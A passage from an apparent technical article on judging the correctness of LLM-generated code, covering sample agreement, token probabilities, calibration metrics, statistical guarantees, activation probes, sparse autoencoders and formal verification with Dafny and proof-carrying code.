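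Drawing more samples does not help when a model consistently makes the same mistake. Ravuri and Amarasinghe prove that the risk of being misled by an unlucky batch of samples shrinks exponentially as the batch grows. If a model produces a certain behaviour half the time, fewer than one in 3,000 batches of 100 programs will contain it 70 times or more. But if the model produces the same wrong behaviour 90% of the time, nearly every batch of 100 will contain that behaviour at least 70 times.

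Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, drew 50 programs from each of four small open models for each of the 378 exercises in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests. Every model failed all 50 attempts on at least about 45 exercises, and CodeLlama did so on about 90. On most exercises, a model either succeeded reliably or never succeeded. These models therefore resemble model A from the earlier example, which fails on the same tasks every time. Agreement can expose such a failure only if the model's wrong programs differ from one another.

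Programs can also agree because of the settings, even when some are wrong. On MBPP, disagreement exposed 81% of GPT-4o's error-prone exercises at a temperature of 1 but only 54% at 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes programs more alike without making them more correct. Agreement also depends on the inputs. If the user leaves out the €50 order, the groups of seven and two merge, confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and two of the nine programs in the merged group are faulty.

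When the programs disagree, the most useful response is often to ask the user about the input on which they differ, as TiCoder does. When they agree, the user can still check the shared output for a few revealing inputs, such as a list with a repeated number. Samples from a second model add independent evidence only where the two models don't share errors.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

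Sampling fifty programs takes about fifty times as much computation as sampling one. Token probabilities require less computation because the model already produces one for each token as it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole program, but that number mainly reflects length. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.97, the whole program has a probability of only 0.2%. Researchers therefore usually average the token probabilities, which here gives 0.97.

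Either way, the result measures how probable the program's wording is. Whether the delivery function calls its variable `total` or `amount` makes no difference to a customer, but the model divides its probability between the two. Ravuri and Amarasinghe give the example of two texts that behave identically and have a probability of 30% each. The behaviour then has a probability of 60%, twice that of either text. A single token can also decide whether a program is correct. In the faulty delivery function that token is the `>`, and its probability has little effect on an average taken over dozens of routine tokens.

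The other option is to ask the model how confident it is. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had models write a program and then, in a separate request, state the probability that it was correct. Users can get this verbal confidence from any model, including those whose providers hide token probabilities. But the answer is also generated text, and Siddiq and colleagues warn that it may reflect habits of language instead of real uncertainty.

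### How to measure calibration

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of programs that turn out correct. For example, 80% of the programs scored 0.8 should be correct. Suppose a model gives five programs a score of 0.9, of which four are correct, and another five a score of 0.6, of which two are correct. The model is overconfident in both groups, by 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

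Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and correctness. To compute it, researchers sort programs into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps across bins, weighting each by the bin's share of the programs. In this example, each bin holds half the programs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Siddiq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's confidence is always 100% but it is right only 20% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.8.

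The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each program's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence score of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct program and 0.81 for a wrong one. The ten programs have a Brier score of 0.225, and a perfect score would be 0.

Six of the ten programs are correct, so a score of 0.6 for every program would have an ECE of 0. It would also be useless for choosing between them. Researchers can detect this with the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over always giving the average success rate:

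skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ Brier score of the constant guess

| Scores given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the model stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 for every program | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, after correction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A low ECE therefore does not show that a score can tell correct programs from wrong ones.

### Confident failures

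Rathnasuriya and Yang found that small models' token probabilities distinguish poorly between passing and failing programs. They studied CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, each with seven or eight billion parameters. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a similarly strengthened version of HumanEval, the average token probability was above 0.90 for both passing and failing programs, with one exception at 0.88. The gaps between the two groups were tiny. For example, OpenCoder's passing programs on MBPP+ averaged 0.924 and its failing ones 0.922.

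On BigCodeBench, whose tasks are harder and rely more on software libraries, two of the models had higher average confidence on failing programs than on passing ones. CodeLlama's averages were 0.956 and 0.943, respectively. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence, none passed, although 6.5% of all its programs did. On MBPP+, the same selection raised CodeLlama's success rate from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%.

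They also tried 23 uncertainty measures on the two easier benchmarks. Given one failing and one passing program, no measure identified the failing one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these measures compare the text or token probabilities of several samples, whereas functional clustering compares samples by running them. Asking a model to judge the code did no better than the other measures.

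Rathnasuriya and Yang acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. But the cause they describe is not specific to small models. Training rewards predicting the next token, and a common mistake can be very predictable. In one of their examples, the model assigns similar confidence to a correct program that compares all pairs of elements in a list and a wrong one that compares only neighbours.

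### Finer scores and rescaling

Averaging token probabilities is especially unhelpful when a model edits existing code, because the model copies most of the tokens. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried scores that focus on the few uncertain decisions. Suppose a revision has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.985, but the minimum is 0.5. They also tested the average of the least likely tokens, and a version that gives more weight to tokens on which later code depends.

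Lin and colleagues compared these scores on 14 open models that repaired bugs, fixed security flaws and responded to code reviews. The finer scores had lower calibration errors than the averages across a wider range of confidence levels, and the simple minimum did best overall. Depending on the test, a revision counted as correct if it matched the developer's own text exactly, was closer to it than the original code was, or satisfied an automatic code checker without triggering new warnings. None of these criteria shows that the revised program does what its users need.

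Rathnasuriya and Yang tried a similar score on programs written from scratch, averaging confidence over the least confident 10% of tokens. It separated passing from failing programs somewhat better on HumanEval+, but on BigCodeBench two models' failing programs again scored higher than their passing ones.

Researchers can also rescale a score after the fact. In Platt scaling, they take programs known to be right or wrong and fit an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Lin and colleagues fitted separate curves for groups of similar tasks, which improved calibration further, mainly for code reviews.

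Rescaling can make a confidence score look far better without making it more useful. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of the average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061. But only 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs pass, and giving every program a confidence of 0.065 would also produce a Brier score of 0.061. The skill score, which measures improvement over that constant guess, was 0.001. Rathnasuriya and Yang found no rescaled score in their study with a skill score above 0.041.

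*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), by the same two researchers, explains why for models that look for defects and security flaws in existing code. Rescaling with a curve that always rises changes the scores but not their order. In the table above, correction turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4, but anyone who can accept only five programs will still pick the same five. For the model CodeBERT, rescaling one measure cut its calibration error from 13% to about 2% but did not change how well it identified which judgements to accept. Rescaling still helps a user who needs to weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would cause. Improving the order requires new information, for example from running the programs or from the model's internal activations.

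A program can pass every functional test and still be open to attack, so confidence in its security has to be justified separately. Siddiq and colleagues collected 36,000 programs from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next for 100 security-sensitive tasks. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood a test attack. They also measured "false trust", the share of programs that were insecure even though the model's confidence was at least 0.8.

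All three models tended to be overconfident. Their confidence that code was secure was better calibrated than their confidence that it worked correctly. Filtering out programs that failed the functional tests improved calibration on small, self-contained tasks, but calibration got worse when the models worked within larger code bases. Using the confidence scores to decide which programs to repair removed few security flaws and often broke working features.

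Some of the measured overconfidence may come from how the question was worded. The researchers asked for the probability that the code was secure "assuming the code passes functional tests", but counted programs that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore answer the question accurately and still appear overconfident.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Even an imperfect score can support a guarantee if someone tests it on a calibration set, meaning past tasks with known verdicts. Suppose a company fixes a threshold of 0.8 in advance and finds 300 programs in its calibration set that reach it. If none is wrong, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most 1% of such programs are wrong. If five are wrong, the observed error rate is 1.7% and the 95% upper limit is about 3.5%.

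If the company instead tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that low error count is partly luck. The company can avoid this by choosing the threshold on half of the calibration set and counting errors on the other half.

This gives the company a rule for abstaining, which is to accept a program if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise send the task to a person or run further checks. Ravuri and Amarasinghe cite work by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, who proved limits on the error rate of language models that abstain in this way. An error rate can be a share of all requests or only of the programs returned, so anyone comparing such results should check which one is reported. A system that answers 10 of 100 requests and gets five wrong has an error rate of 5% over all requests but 50% over the programs it returns.

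Telling the model to abstain is no substitute for such a rule. Rathnasuriya and Yang instructed models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". When asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, OpenCoder still wrote one, but it checked for the sum of two squares.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction set gives the user several candidate programs instead of one program or none. The guarantee might be, for example, that with 95% confidence, the sets contain a correct program for at least 90% of tasks. "Approximately" refers to the 90%, and "probably" refers to the 95%, which allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

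To build such a set, the system includes every candidate whose score reaches a threshold. A calibration task counts as a miss if no correct program for it reaches the threshold. With 100 calibration tasks, the system can use the highest threshold that produces no more than four misses. If the true miss rate were 10%, four or fewer misses would occur only about 2% of the time. Five or fewer would occur almost 6% of the time, which is too often for 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence that the sets contain a correct program for 99% of tasks, the system would need at least 299 calibration tasks and no misses.

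The set can contain only programs the model proposes. In the TiCoder study, none of the model's 100 programs was correct for about 13% of the MBPP exercises, so no selection from them could have brought the miss rate below that. A system that considers every possible program avoids this limit, but its sets can become enormous. Writing such a set as a single program with a gap can keep it readable. For the delivery function, the gap could be the comparison with 50, with `>` and `>=` as the options. The user can then choose between them by saying what an order of exactly €50 should cost.

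The 90% guarantee applies to all tasks together, so it may not hold among the tasks with small sets, even though a small set looks reassuring. Suppose a system handles 100 tasks, returns a single program for 20 of them, and fails to include a correct program for ten. All ten failures could be among those 20, in which case half of the single programs would be wrong even though the guarantee held overall.

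Similarly, an error limit for accepted programs applies to a large number of similar tasks taken together, not to the one program on the user's screen. Even if at most 1% of accepted programs are wrong, her own knowledge of the task may give her good reason to think hers is one of them. For example, if her task involves time zones and she knows that the model often gets those wrong, she should be less confident than the overall figure suggests.

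The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks. Suppose that 5% of a company's accepted programs deal with dates, and that 20% of those are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is then about 1.5%. If another team uses the same threshold but half of its accepted programs deal with dates, its error rate will be about 10%.

The difference can be large. Of CodeLlama's most confident programs, 66% passed on MBPP+ and none passed on BigCodeBench. Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore advise against reusing thresholds for other models or other kinds of work. The same caution applies to new versions of a model. After OpenCoder's developers trained it to follow instructions, the average confidence of its failing programs on MBPP+ rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but confidence separated failing programs from passing ones no better than before. A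 threshold of 0.9 chosen for the earlier version would probably accept many more wrong programs from the new one, so the company would have to collect new verdicts.

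## Reading correctness from inside the model

The scores in the last section came from a model's tokens and their probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from intermediate numbers called activations. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of activations, often several thousand long. The list depends on the token and all the text before it, so the activations at the end of a program can carry information about the whole program. Nobody can tell what activations mean by looking at them, but researchers can search them for patterns that separate correct code from incorrect code.

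### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Building one for correctness takes four steps:

1. Collect programs for many tasks, run each task's tests, and label every program right or wrong.
2. Feed each task and its program through the model and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and use a separate set of tasks to choose the layer that works best.
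4. For a new program, record the same activations and apply the classifier. No test has to run.

The usual choice is a linear probe. For activations h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_d, it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and b is 0.1. The score is then (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × −1) + 0.1 = 0.8, and the probability is 69%.

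The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a program's activations lie along it. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations of the wrong programs from those of the correct ones. This method ranks programs but doesn't give probabilities.

More elaborate probes combine activations from several positions or process the whole sequence, as in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). But as *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out, a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading an answer already in the activations. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on meaningless labels and seeing how well it performs.

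### Picking the correct program out of four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a correctness direction in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used 151 tasks from HumanEval and 457 from BigCodeBench, all of which three larger models, including GPT-4o, had failed. For each task, they took the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by other models. They fitted the direction on a tenth of the tasks. To do this, they subtracted the activations for a wrong program from those for the correct one and took the axis along which these differences varied most. They used another tenth of the tasks to choose the layer and the rest for testing.

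The program furthest along the direction was the reference solution in 41% to 61% of HumanEval tasks and 50% to 56% of BigCodeBench tasks. Random choice picked the reference solution in 27% to 31% of tasks, and choosing by token probabilities or stated confidence picked it in no more than 41% for any model.

In the comparison on BigCodeBench, choosing the program with the highest token probability picked the reference solution only 5% to 6% of the time. Random choice would have picked it several times as often, so the reference solutions must differ systematically from the other programs. The difference is probably one of style, because models wrote all the wrong programs and tend to assign higher probability to model-written code. The fitted direction may therefore reflect the style of the reference solutions as well as their correctness.

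A second experiment removed this difference. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers used the direction to choose one. The table shows the BigCodeBench results for directions fitted on BigCodeBench tasks.

| Model | Reference solution chosen from four, by token probability | Reference solution chosen from four, by direction | Passing program chosen from its own ten, at random | Passing program chosen from its own ten, by direction |
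|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

For all four models, the direction did worse than random choice. The differences were three to eight tasks out of 367, so they may be due to chance, but a direction that tracked only correctness should have done better.

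Directions fitted on five invented tasks beat random choice for three of the four models on each benchmark. But they seldom beat simply asking for one program at a low temperature. OpenCoder solved 11.4% of the BigCodeBench tasks that way, compared with 8.4% using the best direction.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report an average improvement of 51% over a single attempt on BigCodeBench. Random choice gives a 32.5% improvement by the same measure, presumably because the average includes results for users who try several of the ranked programs.

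A follow-up on the same four models, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested 576 combinations of model, data, prompt wording and method. No single combination was best. The researchers also fitted directions on pairs of programs that differed only in one planted fault, such as `!=` in place of `==`. On BigCodeBench, such a direction distinguished these pairs with high accuracy, but that accuracy did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's candidate programs. The original directions may have relied partly on incidental differences between programs, or planted faults may be too unlike the mistakes models make.

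### Correct code or an easy task

A probe can also predict success by detecting which tasks are easy. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3-4B at the last token of the prompt for 444 LiveCodeBench problems. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. The probe's AUROC was still 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length.

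The probe predicted which problems this model tends to solve. It could not have detected a fault in the code, because the model had not yet written any. With such a prediction, a user could learn before the model starts that a task is risky. But every program sampled from the same prompt gets the same score, so the score cannot help the user choose between those programs.

A probe can have a high AUROC even if it cannot tell correct programs from wrong ones within a single task. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy task, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard task, one of them correct. A probe gives every program for the easy task a score of 0.9 and every program for the hard task a score of 0.1. Pairing each correct program with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. The correct program scores higher in 81 pairs and lower in one, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. The AUROC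 is therefore 0.90, although the probe does no better than chance within each task.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found this pattern in two larger open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, and the reverse. Predictions of correctness carried over fairly well, but largely because the predictors identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem. Both models date from 2025, and outside researchers can't run such experiments on closed models.

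Difficulty and style do not fully explain why probes can predict whether code is correct. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Linear probes distinguished passing from failing attempts, and tests that slightly changed a program's meaning suggested that the probes responded to correctness and not just to style. But the probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence, so a user who can already see that measure might gain little from a probe.

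### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A probe finds one useful direction without explaining what it represents. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network stores more concepts than it has activations, and one activation may respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and its decoder uses the features to rebuild the activations:

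z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and f sets small values to zero. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Training uses no labels, so researchers look for features related to correctness afterwards.

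In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They gave it MBPP exercises, each with three test cases in the prompt, and recorded its activations just before it began to write. They then searched all 26 layers for features whose average strength differed most between exercises the model went on to solve and those it failed.

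The best feature for detecting failures had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that get flagged. The best feature for detecting correct programs scored 0.50. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model has reliable internal signs of errors but not of correctness, and suggest using the first feature to alert reviewers.

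The results do not support this claim. Gemma-2-2b solved only 29.9% of the exercises, so a rule that flags every program as incorrect is right about 70% of the time.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag as wrong if the failure feature is strong | 70.3% | 98.5% | 0.82 |
| Flag every program as wrong | 70.1% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Accept as correct if the success feature is strong | 36.2% | 82.8% | 0.50 |
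| Accept every program as correct | 29.9% | 100% | 0.46 |

If the test exercises had the same pass rate, the alarm flags about 98% of programs, and a flagged program is hardly more likely to be wrong than any other. The success feature, which the researchers consider a failure, is slightly more informative than its trivial rule. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, which is better than guessing but weak. The F1 score for failures rose to 0.986 at high temperatures, probably because the model then failed almost every exercise.

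In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies and recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe when the goal is to predict something specific. They think an autoencoder is more useful for exploration, when researchers want a set of features they can reuse for many questions. They also report that some measures of feature interpretability give similar results for trained models and models with random weights, so a plausible label for a feature is weak evidence of what it does.

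### Steering and removal as causal tests

A feature can accompany correct code without contributing to it, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. To test for a causal role, researchers change the feature and see whether the code changes. In steering, they add the feature's direction d to the activations while the model writes, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

They can also remove the feature by editing the model's weights so that no layer can write anything along d.

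Tahimic and Cheng used different features for steering than for detection, choosing those that differed most in how often they were active, so the steering results are not evidence for or against the alarm. Steering towards correct code repaired 4.0% of the wrong programs, including a function meant to count how often each character appears, which had returned zero for all of them. But steering also broke 14.7% of the correct programs. At the usual pass rate, steering 1,000 programs would repair about 28 and break about 44.

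Removing the same feature broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. The feature clearly affects the model's output, but removing it turned working programs into comments or empty text. Removing any feature the model needs to write code at all would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that this one represents correctness.

The attempt to steer the model towards wrong code was less informative. It needed about ten times as much strength, and at that level the model repeated the digit 8 and even steering with an unrelated feature ruined the output. Removing the wrong-code feature repaired 2.2% of wrong programs, while removing the unrelated feature repaired 5.5%.

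Miglani and colleagues similarly found that steering along directions from their probes did not reliably improve the code, while steering against them made it worse. Damaging a program is easier than repairing it, so damage alone is weak evidence that a direction represents correctness.

Even a successful repair would leave some doubt about the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answers through a pathway the model does not normally use, so the result did not show how the unedited model reaches its answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that replacing activations with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can itself change the output. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the intended change to the original activations.

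Campos and colleagues used a more precise causal test. They asked a model whether a program was correct, copied part of its activations into its judgement of another program, and searched for the part that transferred the "Yes" or "No" answer. When the programming language changed, a probe limited to this part best predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right, with an AUROC 0.09 higher than that of the model's own confidence. No method stood out on gpt-oss, and predictions about verdicts did not transfer reliably between the two benchmarks for either model.

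### Finding the lines that need changing

A single score for a long program doesn't show a reviewer where to look. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained probes to estimate the probability that each line can stay as it is. In one of their examples, which resembles the delivery function, GPT-4o wrote a program to rotate the digits of a number, and only one token, the comparison `>=`, needed repair.

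To label individual lines as correct or wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempt 1,775 problems from four datasets. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models proposed repairs, and the researchers kept the smallest one that passed. Every line the repair changed counted as wrong. If no repair worked, they compared the program with a reference solution, or dropped the program if there was none. They dropped 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs this way, so the results leave out many of the hardest failures. On LiveCodeBench, the successful repairs changed 46% of a program's tokens on average, so they were closer to rewrites than to fixes of single lines.

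Gros and Devanbu could not see GPT-4o's activations, so they fed the code it generated to small open models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained probes on those models' activations. Each probe reduces each token's activations to 32 numbers, takes the largest value of each number across the tokens in a line, and converts the result into a probability as a linear probe does.

The table gives skill scores for GPT-4o's lines after Platt scaling, where 0 again means no better than a constant guess. RepoCod contains tasks from popular GitHub projects. The probes in the last column had no RepoCod tasks in their training data.

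| Source of the confidence score | All four datasets together | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five more samples | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Asking GPT-4o about each line | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on the 0.5-billion model | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on the 7-billion model | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The probes were best when they had been trained on similar tasks. On unfamiliar code from real projects, comparing a few more samples worked better and needed only a small set of labels for the rescaling.

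On code that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote, the probe on its own activations had a skill score of 0.33, and the probe on the much smaller model's activations had 0.31. Nearly all of the useful information was therefore available to another model that had only read the code. When Gros and Devanbu left RepoCod out of the training data, the score of the probe on Qwen's activations fell to 0.01 on that dataset.

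### How much confidence a probe can justify

A probe reads a signal from inside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's confident wording about its own work. But probes make mistakes too, so the updating rule also applies to their verdicts. Suppose a probe accepts 80% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70. If 70% of a model's programs are correct, acceptance by the probe raises confidence to 82%, compared with 92% for the weak check in the first section.

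A probe trained on test results learns to predict whether code passes its tests. If a suite has no order of exactly €50, the faulty delivery function passes, and the probe's training data labels a wrong program correct. Random labelling errors mostly weaken a probe, but consistent ones train it to miss the same mistakes as the tests. A user who has good tests can run them, so a probe is more useful for code without tests, provided that its developers trained it on tasks with good tests.

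The model may also have misread the request. In the example of removing duplicates, the program that does the wrong job may correctly solve the task as the model represents it. The user's intention was never in the prompt, so it can't be in the activations. At best, the activations might show that the request has two readings, which would be a good reason to ask the user. Gros and Devanbu describe wrong code as failing to match the user's intent, partly because uncertainty can come from an ambiguous prompt.

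Researchers have to fit a new direction for each model, because activations are laid out differently in different models. Some also fit separate probes for different kinds of code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language, type of security weakness and predicted outcome. Related versions of a model may share some structure. Tahimic and Cheng's steering feature still repaired 2.9% of wrong programs after Google had trained the model to follow instructions, but this small effect doesn't remove the need to check calibration again after an update.

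Most users of closed models cannot see the model's activations. A provider could run a probe and show its score, but users would need evidence that the score is accurate on tasks like theirs. Users could instead run a probe on a small open model that reads the code, as Gros and Devanbu did. This probe would provide evidence only about the code itself, as a human reader would, because the small model's activations don't show how the closed model wrote it.

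A signal too weak to justify accepting code can still help people decide what to check first. Probes reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and Campos and colleagues propose using probes to decide when to run slower checks, not to replace those checks. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues needed less than four seconds on average to fit a direction and 0.4 seconds per task to apply it. They ranked the code without running it, which helps when tests are slow or the code might be harmful.

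Suppose a team receives 100 programs, 30 of them wrong, and has time to review 20 carefully. If it picks them at random, the 20 will include six wrong ones on average. If a probe ranks the programs by how likely they are to be wrong, and 12 of the top 20 are wrong, the team can find twice as many for the same work. But 18 of the other 80 programs are still wrong, so the chance that an unreviewed program is wrong has fallen only from 30% to 22.5%. A good score from this probe would therefore not justify using a program without another check.

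## Proving that code meets its specification

Tests, probes and agreement between samples all leave some chance that a wrong program passes. A proof can remove that chance for everything the specification covers, because it applies to every permitted input. In formal verification, someone writes the specification in logic, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

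Finding a proof may take great skill, but a program can always check whether a proof follows the rules. Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that 300 lines of Python are enough for such a checker.

The check works the same way whether a professor, a language model or a random generator wrote the proof. By the updating rule from the first section, if no wrong program can pass a check, a pass justifies full confidence however unreliable the author is. The user therefore doesn't need to know the model's track record or how the model works. The specification could still be wrong, or the checking could have a fault.

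The idea of sending software together with its own proof dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted the core of an operating system to run programs from untrusted sources safely. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in detail:

1. Whoever will run the code publishes a safety policy, which is a set of formal rules about such things as which parts of memory a program may read.
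2. The producer sends a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient works out from the program which logical statement the proof must establish, and then checks the proof. This prevents the producer from sending a valid proof about some other program.
4. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the program any number of times without further checks.

If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is safe too. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages for an application. Operating systems usually interpreted filters written in a restricted language and checked their memory accesses as they ran. Necula's filters were hand-tuned machine-level code with proofs attached. They ran ten times as fast as the interpreted ones, and checking a proof took milliseconds.

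These proofs covered safety but not full correctness. Necula's main example adds up the numbers in a list, and a version that always returned 0 would have satisfied the same policy. He also thought this method was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, partly because it is hard to find loop invariants, which the next example explains.

### Proving that a function finds the largest element

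This function, written in the verification language Dafny, returns the largest element of an array. The first four lines are the specification, and a model could write the rest.

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
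    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition, written after `requires`, is that the array isn't empty. The two parts of the postcondition, each written after `ensures`, are that the result m equals some element of the array and that no element is larger than m. Without the first part, a program could return a number larger than anything in the array and still pass verification.

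The loop goes through the array and keeps the largest element so far in m. A verifier can't run the loop on every possible array, because there are infinitely many, so it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every iteration. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the first i elements. The verifier derives a set of logical conditions from the code, the specification and the invariant.

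| Condition | What must be true | Why it is true here |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The invariant holds before the first round | With i = 1, m is a[0], the only element so far |
| Round | If the invariant holds before a round, it holds after it | If a[i] is larger than m, it becomes the new m. Otherwise m is still the largest |
| End | When the loop stops, the invariant implies the postcondition | The loop stops when i equals the array's length, so the first i elements are the whole array |
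| Access | The code reads only positions that exist | The array isn't empty, and i is below its length inside the loop |
| Termination | The loop stops eventually | The number of elements left falls by one each round |

The start and round conditions together imply that the invariant holds after any number of rounds. This is mathematical induction, and it lets a short proof cover arrays of every length.

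Suppose the model writes `while i < a.Length - 1`, so the loop stops one element early. The program then returns 5 for [3, 5, 9]. Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition, because the invariant may not cover the last element when the loop stops. With the array [0, 1], for example, the loop never runs, so m stays at 0 even though the last element is larger. A random test would often miss the fault. If each test used 1,000 different numbers in random order, the largest would come last in only one of every 1,000 tests on average.

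The opposite mistake, `while i <= a.Length`, makes the loop try to read a fourth element of [3, 5, 9], so the access condition fails.

A correct program can also fail verification. If the author leaves out the last invariant line, the verifier has no information about how m compares with the other elements when the loop ends, so it can't prove the postcondition. A failed check therefore means either the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete. Finding a missing invariant used to require expensive expert work, but a model can now use the error message to try again.

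### Solvers and kernels

Dafny translates a program into an intermediate language called Boogie, then passes the logical conditions to an automatic solver called Z3 (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *From Natural Language to Verified Code*). Verus works similarly for Rust programs. The solver looks for values that make a condition false. If it can show that none exist, the condition holds for all inputs, and any values it does find can serve as a counterexample.

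The solver may also fail to reach an answer. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reports that it is easy to write a condition that keeps a solver running for hours, with no sign of whether it will ever finish. Frequent users learn to write code that the solver can handle.

Lean is both a programming language and a tool for writing proofs. A user who wants the largest element of a list could state the specification as a theorem about a function called `largest`:

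```
theorem largest_correct (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
  largest a h ∈ a ∧ ∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ largest a h
```

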